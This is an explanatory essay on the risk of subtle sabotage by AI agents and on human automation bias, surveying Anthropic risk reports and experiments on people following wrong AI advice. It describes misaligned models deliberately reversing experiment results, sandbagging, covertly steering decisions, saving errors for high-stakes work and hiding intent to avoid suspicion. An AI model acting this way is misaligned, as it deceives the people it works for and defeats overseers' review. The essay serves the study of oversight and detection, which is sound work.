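# Human deference to AI and the risk of subtle sabotage

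## How sabotage can pass as honest error

As people hand more technical work to AI systems, AI developers and safety researchers are studying the risk of subtle sabotage, in which a system deliberately does some of its work badly in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. The damage would depend heavily on who reviews the work and how readily they accept it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new safety filter makes its chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice. A researcher asks an AI agent (a model that can run programs and carry a task through many steps) to run the comparison and write it up. The agent's code mixes up the results with and without the filter, so the agent reports that the filter helps when it makes things worse. The researcher has four more write-ups to read that afternoon, and this one reads well and has the result the team expected. The researcher approves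 it and the company ships the filter.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans for this kind of event. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists as one route to catastrophe a model that tampers with a few well-chosen experiments to reverse their outcomes.

### Mistake, low effort or sabotage

The agent in the example may have mixed up the groups through an honest mistake of a kind common in programming. It may have put in too little effort and skipped a check that would have exposed the problem. Or it may have swapped the groups on purpose. Only the last is sabotage, which is deliberately harmful work by a person or system trusted to do the job well. An AI that did this would be a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject.

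Low effort can be an honest failing, but it can also be deliberate. Deliberately performing worse than one can is usually called sandbagging, and Anthropic treats it as a separate danger from tampering with an experiment. Each act of sandbagging can be simple, but a model would have to do it very often to ruin a research programme, and people would have reason to investigate if the model failed more often than its ability elsewhere suggested it should.

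The researcher in the example cannot tell these causes apart, because all of them can leave behind the same code and the same chart. With a human colleague, the researcher could look for other evidence, such as a grudge or a second job. The nearest equivalent with an AI agent is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which helps only if the model writes down the relevant part. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this unlikely, and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from that model was very low.

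Anthropic's definitions show how awkward it is to define sabotage by intent. In February 2026, its definition covered a model that altered the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". By April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had explicitly excluded "honest mistakes" from the threat being assessed. Its August report, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model and says it "need not be observable", even when the output looks benign. The later definitions are cleaner, since a clumsy model and a hostile one call for different remedies. But they depend on something a reviewer cannot see in the finished work. The February wording has the advantage of covering both cases, because a reversed safety result misleads the company just as badly whether or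 not the model intended it.

### Deference and automation bias

Deference means accepting another's output without checking whether it is right. The researcher who approved the write-up deferred to the agent. Automation bias is the narrower tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. If the write-up included a table of raw counts that plainly contradicted its conclusion, and the researcher still approved it, that would be automation bias as well as deference.

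The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) applied the idea to AI in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, and they worry that it erodes a user's ability to control the system at all. Parasuraman and Riley instead use the word "misuse" for overreliance on automation that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They list workload among the things that affect how well people monitor a machine, and having four more write-ups to get through in an afternoon adds to that workload.

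Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer looks no further because an automatic code checker reported nothing. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when the agent recommends shipping the filter and the company does so although the raw counts are evidence against shipping it.

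### The flight-simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, gives the fullest account. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever the plane passed a point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Each student completed eight runs of about eight minutes, with 100 of these events in total.

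Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and on six others it gave a wrong instruction that students could have caught by glancing at the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%). Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't seem to explain their errors.

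In a follow-up, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine was failing, and told them how reliable each source was. On average the students showed no bias toward the computer, and they mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the students in the simulator probably never looked at the gauges, rather than weighing them against the aid and siding with the aid. The inference is not certain, because the written exercise had no joystick and no time pressure, but it fits the rest of the evidence. If it is right, a reviewer who has the contradicting evidence in plain view will tend to use it, and the hard part is getting the reviewer to look.

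In another simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's group tried adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and telling people during training that they must verify. None of these measurably reduced how often students followed wrong instructions or missed events that the aid failed to announce, which should concern any organisation that plans to rely on another reviewer and a reminder. Training that explained the two errors and people's tendency to make them reduced the first kind, with students following an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training. It did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

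Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which pilots did no better than students earning course credit. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the cockpit's alert system indicated an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors, though that may only mean that careful people feel accountable.

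It is hard to judge how far this carries over to someone reading an AI agent's analysis. The reader has more time than the students had, but a research write-up has no equivalent of a gauge that everyone knows is right.

### When deference is reasonable

The students had good reason to use the aid. Across all 100 events, those who had it responded correctly 88.67 times on average, compared with 83.68 for those who did not. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong.

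Students with the aid still did better overall because every event counted the same. If a failure on any of those twelve events had counted twice as much as a failure elsewhere, the students without the aid would have come out ahead.

The researcher with the pile of write-ups faces a similar sum. Say that 2% of the agent's analyses contain a flaw that reverses the result, that an hour of checking finds such a flaw 60% of the time, and that a flaw that gets through wastes 40 hours of other people's work. The hour of checking then saves on average

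0.02 × 0.6 × 40 = 0.48 hours,

which is less than it costs. A sensible researcher skips the check. For a result so important that an error would waste 400 hours, the same check saves 4.8 hours and is well worth doing. A reviewer whose habits come from the ordinary case will therefore check the important case too little.

Sabotage makes this worse in two ways. First, honest mistakes occur more or less regardless of how important the work is, whereas a misaligned model could save its errors for the work where they do the most harm. Second, the 2% comes from the agent's record on ordinary tasks, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves on a task it has some reason to spoil. A hostile assistant has the same track record as a fallible one until it acts, so people may give it a degree of deference that is reasonable for the fallible one but badly misplaced here.

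### Putting numbers on review

Four rates describe how well a review process performs, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose the agent produces 1,000 analyses, 20 of which contain a flaw that reverses the result.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain what the reviewer is looking for. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

The detection rate is the share of harmful errors that reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, it is 60%. This rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%.

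A false alarm is sound work that a reviewer wrongly flags. If reviewers object to 49 of the 980 sound analyses, their false-alarm rate is only 5%, but 49 of their 61 objections, about 80%, are mistaken. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about 98% of the same reviewers' objections would be mistaken. Reviewers who are usually wrong when they object may well start to object less.

The attribution rate is the share of caught errors that reviewers recognise as deliberate. Suppose a misaligned model inserted 20 flaws on purpose and reviewers caught 12. If they suspect sabotage in three of those and fix the other nine as ordinary bugs, the attribution rate is 25%.

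Those nine misreadings are understandable. In most workplaces nearly every error is honest, so a reviewer who suspected malice each time would almost always be wrong and would be very hard to work with.

### What a damage estimate needs

Anyone who wants to estimate how much harm a misaligned model could do through errors of this kind has to answer four questions:

1. How often does the model attempt sabotage when it has the chance? (This is its propensity, as distinct from whether it could succeed.)
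2. How often do reviewers catch the attempt?
3. When they catch it, do they recognise it as deliberate?
4. How much harm does each act that gets through do?

Anthropic divides the problem along similar lines. In the April update, it assessed separately whether a model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed. In Mowshowitz's account, the August report multiplies the probability of a type of misalignment by its expected harm and by the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Mowshowitz agrees that the multiplication is correct but calls it an accounting identity, useful only if somebody can measure the terms. The four questions above are likewise useful only if somebody can measure the answers.

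Whether reviewers recognise a flaw as sabotage matters mainly for later attempts. They can fix a flaw without knowing that it was deliberate, but recognising it as sabotage can end the whole series of attempts. Anthropic's February report relies on this when it argues that "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead the company to remove a model from key uses or monitor it much more closely. If a model's failures all pass for bugs, none of them is unambiguous, and the model can stay in use even after reviewers catch most of its attempts.

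Most of the available evidence concerns only how often reviewers catch errors. It comes largely from studies of honest mistakes or of planted errors, which experimenters insert to see whether reviewers will find them. These studies cannot show how often a model would attempt sabotage, and reviewers in them are rarely asked whether an error looked deliberate. The detection rates may also be too high or too low for sabotage, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a saboteur would choose. Overestimates are probably more likely, because a saboteur, unlike someone making an honest mistake, can choose where the error goes.

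## Business decisions made with a misleading AI adviser

*Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes an early experiment in which Anthropic asked people to make fictional business decisions with help from an AI model. The decisions depended on more material than participants could absorb on their own. Anthropic told some of the models to steer people to a wrong decision without appearing suspicious, and varied how hard they should push. A control model did not try to influence anyone. Anthropic recorded whether each person decided correctly and asked how suspicious the model had seemed.

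People who worked with the most aggressive model were less likely to decide correctly and more suspicious of the model. The subtler models had no statistically significant effect on decisions, but a small experiment like this one can easily miss a real effect. Suppose each model advised 20 people, and 16 of them decided correctly with the control model but only 13 with a subtle one. Three extra bad decisions in 20 would be a serious problem for a real company, but the difference would not be statistically significant with so few people. Anthropic's summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and it includes no participant numbers, decision rates or suspicion scores.

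Many participants noticed the attempt to mislead them, or found it when they checked the model's work. Others seemed to accept the advice without scepticism. Anthropic therefore suggested that "apathy or excessive trust" might explain the wrong decisions, rather than skilled manipulation by the model.

The models in Anthropic's demonstrations were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. Newer models should do more damage if skilled manipulation caused the bad decisions, but even a weak model could have misled people who weren't checking. The result is also hard to interpret because participants lost nothing by deciding badly, so they may have been more careless than a manager would be. However, people in an experiment may also expect a trick, which a manager who has used the same assistant for months probably does not.

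### Trust or skilled manipulation

If people accept whatever the model tells them, a bare wrong answer should mislead about as many of them as a long argument for it. Most of the bad decisions should come from people who never looked at the source material, and those people should be no more suspicious than people who had the control model. If the model's skill at persuasion matters more, arguments should mislead many more people than bare answers do, including some who check the source material.

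Anthropic's account of who noticed and who didn't fits the first explanation fairly well. The difference between the aggressive and subtle models fits it less well, because someone who accepts everything should follow a quiet recommendation as readily as a forceful one. Perhaps the subtler models never clearly recommended the wrong option, or perhaps the study had too few participants to detect their effect. The results also don't show whether participants were apathetic or trusted the model. Paying people for correct decisions would help distinguish the two, since it should make apathetic people check more but have less effect on people who believe the model is right.

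One experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a clean test. In it, 420 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability. For each student, the researchers picked the correct answer the student was most confident in (95% on average) and had an AI adviser disagree with it. Some students saw only one line stating the wrong answer, while others could discuss the question with the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes.

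The single line changed 17% of students' answers, and the conversation changed 42%. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have changed by chance. So some students gave up a correct answer they were nearly certain of because a machine contradicted it without giving a reason. Trust alone cannot explain these results, however, because the conversation more than doubled the rate.

People who start out unsure are much easier to mislead. In another experiment, the adviser disagreed with students on questions where their confidence averaged 23%, and nobody told them the right answers along the way. About nine in ten adopted the adviser's answer, with no measurable difference between true and false answers. After pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 50% confident in their own answer were only about 1 percentage point more likely to accept a true claim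 than a false one, compared with about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Anthropic's participants, who had more material than they could read, were probably closer to the unsure students.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to Anthropic's reading. In the study, 233 people made hypothetical choices about purchases or personal conflicts. One AI agent secretly aimed to steer people towards harmful options, and another had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the personal scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the first agent and 41.5% with the second, against 12.8% with a neutral agent. The tactics made no measurable difference in the purchasing scenarios either.

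These experiments suggest that Anthropic was about half right. Many people follow wrong advice without being manipulated. More follow it when a model argues fluently, which any current model can do, but the extra tactics added little.

### What a track record does

In the experiment with the confident students, each adviser had been either right on all four earlier questions or wrong on all four before the last question. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. Every adviser was wrong on the last question.

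The table shows how often students who had a conversation followed it.

| | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who weren't told the correct answers trusted an adviser that had misled them on four occasions about as much as one that had helped them on four (chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%). Learning the answers protected students well against the adviser that was always wrong. But it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the adviser that had been right until its last recommendation, because students who had seen it succeed followed that wrong advice far more often.

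That second result is worrying for anyone who plans to catch sabotage through feedback. Feedback would expose an incompetent adviser, but if a misaligned model sabotaged only important work, prompt feedback on its ordinary work would build the trust it later exploited.

### Influence and suspicion

The aggressive model in Anthropic's experiment changed more decisions but also made people more suspicious. If that trade-off held generally, it would limit how much damage a misaligned adviser could do before someone investigated it.

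*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from an online catalogue, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot that had been told to promote the sponsored books and, in some cases, to hide that it was doing so.

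| | Chose a sponsored book | Increase over search | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | | about 12% |
| Chatbot told to promote | 61.2% | 38.8 points | 22.3% |
| Chatbot told to promote and hide it | 40.7% | 18.3 points | 14.6% |

(The 12% is an estimate worked out from the accuracy rates that Salvi and colleagues give.)

The chatbot lost about half of its extra influence when it hid the promotion. Whether concealment was still worthwhile depends on whether one counts all reports of bias or only those above the level seen with the search engine. If all reports are counted, concealment looks worse: the chatbot that did not hide its aim gained about 1.7 extra sponsored choices for each person who reported bias, and the one that hid it gained about 1.3. But roughly 12% of people reported bias even with the search engine, and their guesses about which books it favoured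 were close to chance. Subtracting that background level raises the figures to nearly 4 extra choices per additional report without concealment and about 7 with it. The figure of 7 is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of less than 3 percentage points in how many people reported bias.

Frequent false alarms can make subtle sabotage by an AI adviser harder to notice. An organisation that has learned to ignore complaints about the adviser, because they regularly come to nothing, may also ignore complaints caused by sabotage. A saboteur gains little from subtlety if the organisation investigates every complaint.

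Choosing a book is a matter of taste, though, so these participants had no wrong answer to catch. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. A manager who found that an adviser had falsified a sales forecast would presumably react more strongly.

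In the purchasing scenarios of Sabour's experiment, 13.2% of people who dealt with the simpler manipulative agent mentioned ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those who dealt with the agent that used psychological tactics. Those percentages probably represent 5 and 11 people in groups of 38, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger study. But it suggests that clumsy psychological tactics can raise suspicion without adding influence. The trade-off between influence and suspicion therefore isn't fixed, and a more capable model might find ways to improve it.

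### Noticing is not the same as resisting

Suspecting an AI adviser doesn't protect people who still follow its advice. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot's steering affected people's choices even when they correctly guessed which book it was promoting. When Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored," 55.5% still chose one, not significantly below the 61.2% who did so without any warning.

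Warnings can make people less likely to follow a chatbot's manipulative advice. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. They could flag anything that looked manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. When a separate AI system warned people as it detected manipulation, they followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% without warnings, even though they did not report being any more aware of manipulation.

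Timing may explain why the warnings in this experiment helped when the "Verify" reminder in the flight simulator did not. The reminder was always there, so it didn't show people which instruction to doubt, whereas the warnings appeared only when the separate system had detected something. The warnings therefore depend on what that system can detect, and one trained to recognise flattery may miss a false number in a spreadsheet. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had only about 30 people.

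Even people who realise that an adviser is unreliable may not be able to tell why. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether their adviser had made errors and whether someone had instructed it to mislead them. Students whose adviser had been wrong on all four early questions gave average ratings of 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deliberate deception. Students whose adviser had been right on those questions gave average ratings of 4.3 and 4.2. Suspicion of deception rose with perceived error, so it was almost no help in judging intent. People in a real workplace might likewise rarely attribute bad advice to sabotage.

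### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A misaligned adviser might also nudge people's views slowly, over many conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

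Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument.

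This is good evidence about political opinions in everyday use, but much weaker evidence about false facts in a piece of work. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise, so its small effect may reflect a lack of opportunities more than the weakness of covert argument. An AI agent that writes a report on the policy has the reader's attention on the topic from the first line. The people in the experiment also already held a view, which the chatbot argued against. A manager who asks for a market analysis usually has no figure in mind to defend, so the agent doesn't have to change the manager's opinion and only needs the manager not to check its figures.

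Moving opinion by an average of 1 point across a large group does little to any one person, but a single false figure can reverse a business decision if the right person accepts it. The result is more reassuring about a slow campaign, such as a model trying over several months to talk engineers out of a safety precaution they believe in. If the topic came up only occasionally, the engineers might well keep their view.

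Beliefs about facts seem easier to shift when people are unsure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. People who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative than others rated the model debunking it, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards. The models argued openly, so the experiment did not test covert influence, but it shows that a misleading adviser can change what people believe and gain more of their trust.

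Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. But in a business, someone would first have to discover that the advice was false, and by then the company might already have signed a contract based on it.

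## Teachers and doctors shown wrong AI output

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public with no special knowledge of the question they were given. A company that relies on human review would normally pick reviewers who know the subject, and we would expect them to be harder to mislead. Several recent experiments with teachers and doctors test this.

### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

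In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to check a proposed mark. Each teacher saw one student's work in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10, which was always incorrect. About half the teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest were told that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

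In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair mark, which they called the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 in either version, while one who raised it to 7 in the harsh version had a gap of 1.

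| Proposed mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label in the harsh version. This figure is based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. They found no significant effect in the lenient version, although the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect of 0.30 points. When they analysed both versions together, the label had a significantly larger effect in the harsh version.

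An extra 0.2 or 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is a small effect. The more striking result in the table is that teachers stayed far from the fair mark whoever had supposedly proposed the 5. The average gap was between 46% and 64% of the original three-point error, even though the list of right and wrong answers was on the screen. Skitka's written exercise about the two engines had suggested that people mostly use contradicting evidence when they can see it, but many of these teachers seem to have used it only in part.

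Some of that may not have been error. Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so nobody knows how close to 8 or 2 they would have come without one. Several said in their comments that they consider illness, learning difficulties or a hard home life when they grade. They also had little reason to be careful, since the survey took about seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explained why an AI's harsh mark is harder to overrule than a colleague's: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this is thin. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and lenient versions. If the explanation is still right, an organisation that uses AI to screen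 research proposals should worry that nobody will challenge harsh verdicts on good proposals.

The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Monash presents this as one of the most striking findings. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious because the intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of their comparison groups. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing reviewers by age, but it gives no sign that confidence with technology protects teachers from the effect.

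### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

The teachers saw only a number, but a doctor who consults a chatbot also gets a fluent explanation. The experiments on business advice and confident students suggest that such explanations make wrong advice more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025.

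All 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources. Half the doctors could see the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors into three of the six. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

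Three other doctors, who did not know which advice each participant had received, scored each diagnosis together with the evidence offered for it and the proposed next steps. Doctors with sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). When only the correctness of the first-choice diagnosis was scored, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

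These averages appear to cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups had sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about twice the average for those patients. Doctors shown the planted errors would then have made the right first choice for between 54% and 62% of those patients, compared with about 90% for doctors given sound advice. That is a big drop, but the doctors would still have been right in most of the cases with errors.

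The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show that the course was useless. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from doctors missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. This distinction makes no difference to patients, but it matters for estimating how much harm a saboteur could add.

Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven of them rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the product some credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced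 readers, who rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, rated only 45.5% correctly when it was wrong.

It isn't clear why the radiologists were so much easier to mislead than the doctors in Pakistan. The run of ten correct suggestions probably contributed, since the students in Jones's experiment also followed a wrong adviser far more often after seeing it succeed. Neighbouring ratings on a mammogram scale can be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion may change which one a radiologist chooses. Every radiologist also saw the suggestions, while some of the doctors never consulted the model.

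### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) included the comparison that the medical trial lacked. They gave people seven puzzles of a kind where the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

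In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the chatbot was randomly set to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

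Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Their main evidence is that people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates how much people deferred, because more than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong, and presumably many of those people chose the same tempting answer the chatbot gave.

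The drop in accuracy is a better guide. Wrong advice cost about 14 percentage points overall, but people opened the chatbot on only 53% of the puzzles where it would have misled them. If it had no effect while it stayed closed, it cost

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

on the puzzles where people did open it. So roughly one wrong recommendation in four turned an answer that would have been right into a wrong one. This is much lower than 80%, but it is still a high price for asking a question.

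People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy overall but did not reliably change how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers.

### Payment, feedback and warnings

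In the third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tried to make participants more careful. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also accepted correct answers slightly more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they hadn't just become suspicious of all its answers.

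This is one of the larger improvements in the experiments on wrong advice, but it looks less impressive next to how the same people did on the one puzzle each had to solve without the chatbot.

| Share of puzzles solved | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall. Wrong advice still lowered their scores by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 in the other group. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm. A motivated reviewer will probably catch more errors than an unmotivated one but still do worse than with no AI advice.

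Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only as a package, so their results don't show which of them helped. Feedback may have worked partly because the chatbot was wrong so often that people could discover it was unreliable after a few puzzles. A few tasks would not be enough to expose a model that rarely sabotaged its work. An organisation also can't give feedback on errors that nobody has found. Payment doesn't have this problem, so it would be useful to test it alone.

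In Monash's article, Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. This is an opinion, since neither the teachers' experiment nor the doctors' trial compared people who had been warned with people who had not. But it fits the finding that the flight simulator's permanent "Verify" label did not measurably help, while alerts about particular chatbot messages did. The doctors' course also weakly suggests that general instruction is not enough, since doctors were still quite susceptible to being misled after 20 hours of it.

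A general warning also leaves people to decide which answers to doubt, and they may not be good at it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students did not appear to distinguish reliably between cases where AI had improved their diagnosis and cases where it had made it worse. If people can't tell the difference, a warning may make them reject more good and bad advice alike.

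### Experts who rely on AI too little

Rejecting too much advice is also a problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI model's estimate of how likely each condition was, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored their answers against readings of the same X-rays by five experienced chest specialists.

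The model's estimates were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their own estimates towards the model's. Its estimates made them more accurate when its confidence was very high and less accurate when its confidence was low. Seeing the clinical history, which the model did not have, did improve their readings.

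To find out what was going wrong, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. In simplified form, their model is

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

where b is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence and d the weight given to their own view. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1. Automation bias, in this model, means that b is larger than d. The radiologists had the opposite fault, with b smaller than d, which the researchers call automation neglect.

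Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has fluid around the lung, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is 16 times as likely if the fluid is there as if it isn't. The odds should become 16 to 4, or 80%. A radiologist with b = 0.5 and d = 1 multiplies the odds by only 4 (the square root of 16) and ends up at 50%. This radiologist has raised their estimate by 30 percentage points because of the AI but has still given it too little weight.

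Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting the AI's output could not by itself have made the AI harmful, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still gains something from it. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its output was based on the same X-ray they were reading. If a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to the wrong conclusion, the AI's agreement adds very little evidence, but the radiologist counts the shadow twice.

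That mistake could matter in other kinds of review. An engineer might read an AI agent's summary of an experiment, form an impression, and then ask the same agent to confirm it. The engineer would have only one source of evidence but may feel as if there were two.

### How people can rely on AI too much and too little

A second experiment, involving two of these researchers, found both faults in the same people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had online participants judge whether factual statements were true. For each statement, participants could see GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and had a link to a Google search on the subject. They learned the correct answer after each statement. The researchers recorded how long participants took, whether they clicked the link and whether they reported using another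 source.

When the AI was very confident, participants did worse than they would have done by copying it, and they also put less effort into those statements. People who make little effort can still overrule the AI if they look at a statement briefly and feel that it is wrong. The researchers concluded that participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but had too much confidence in their own judgement.

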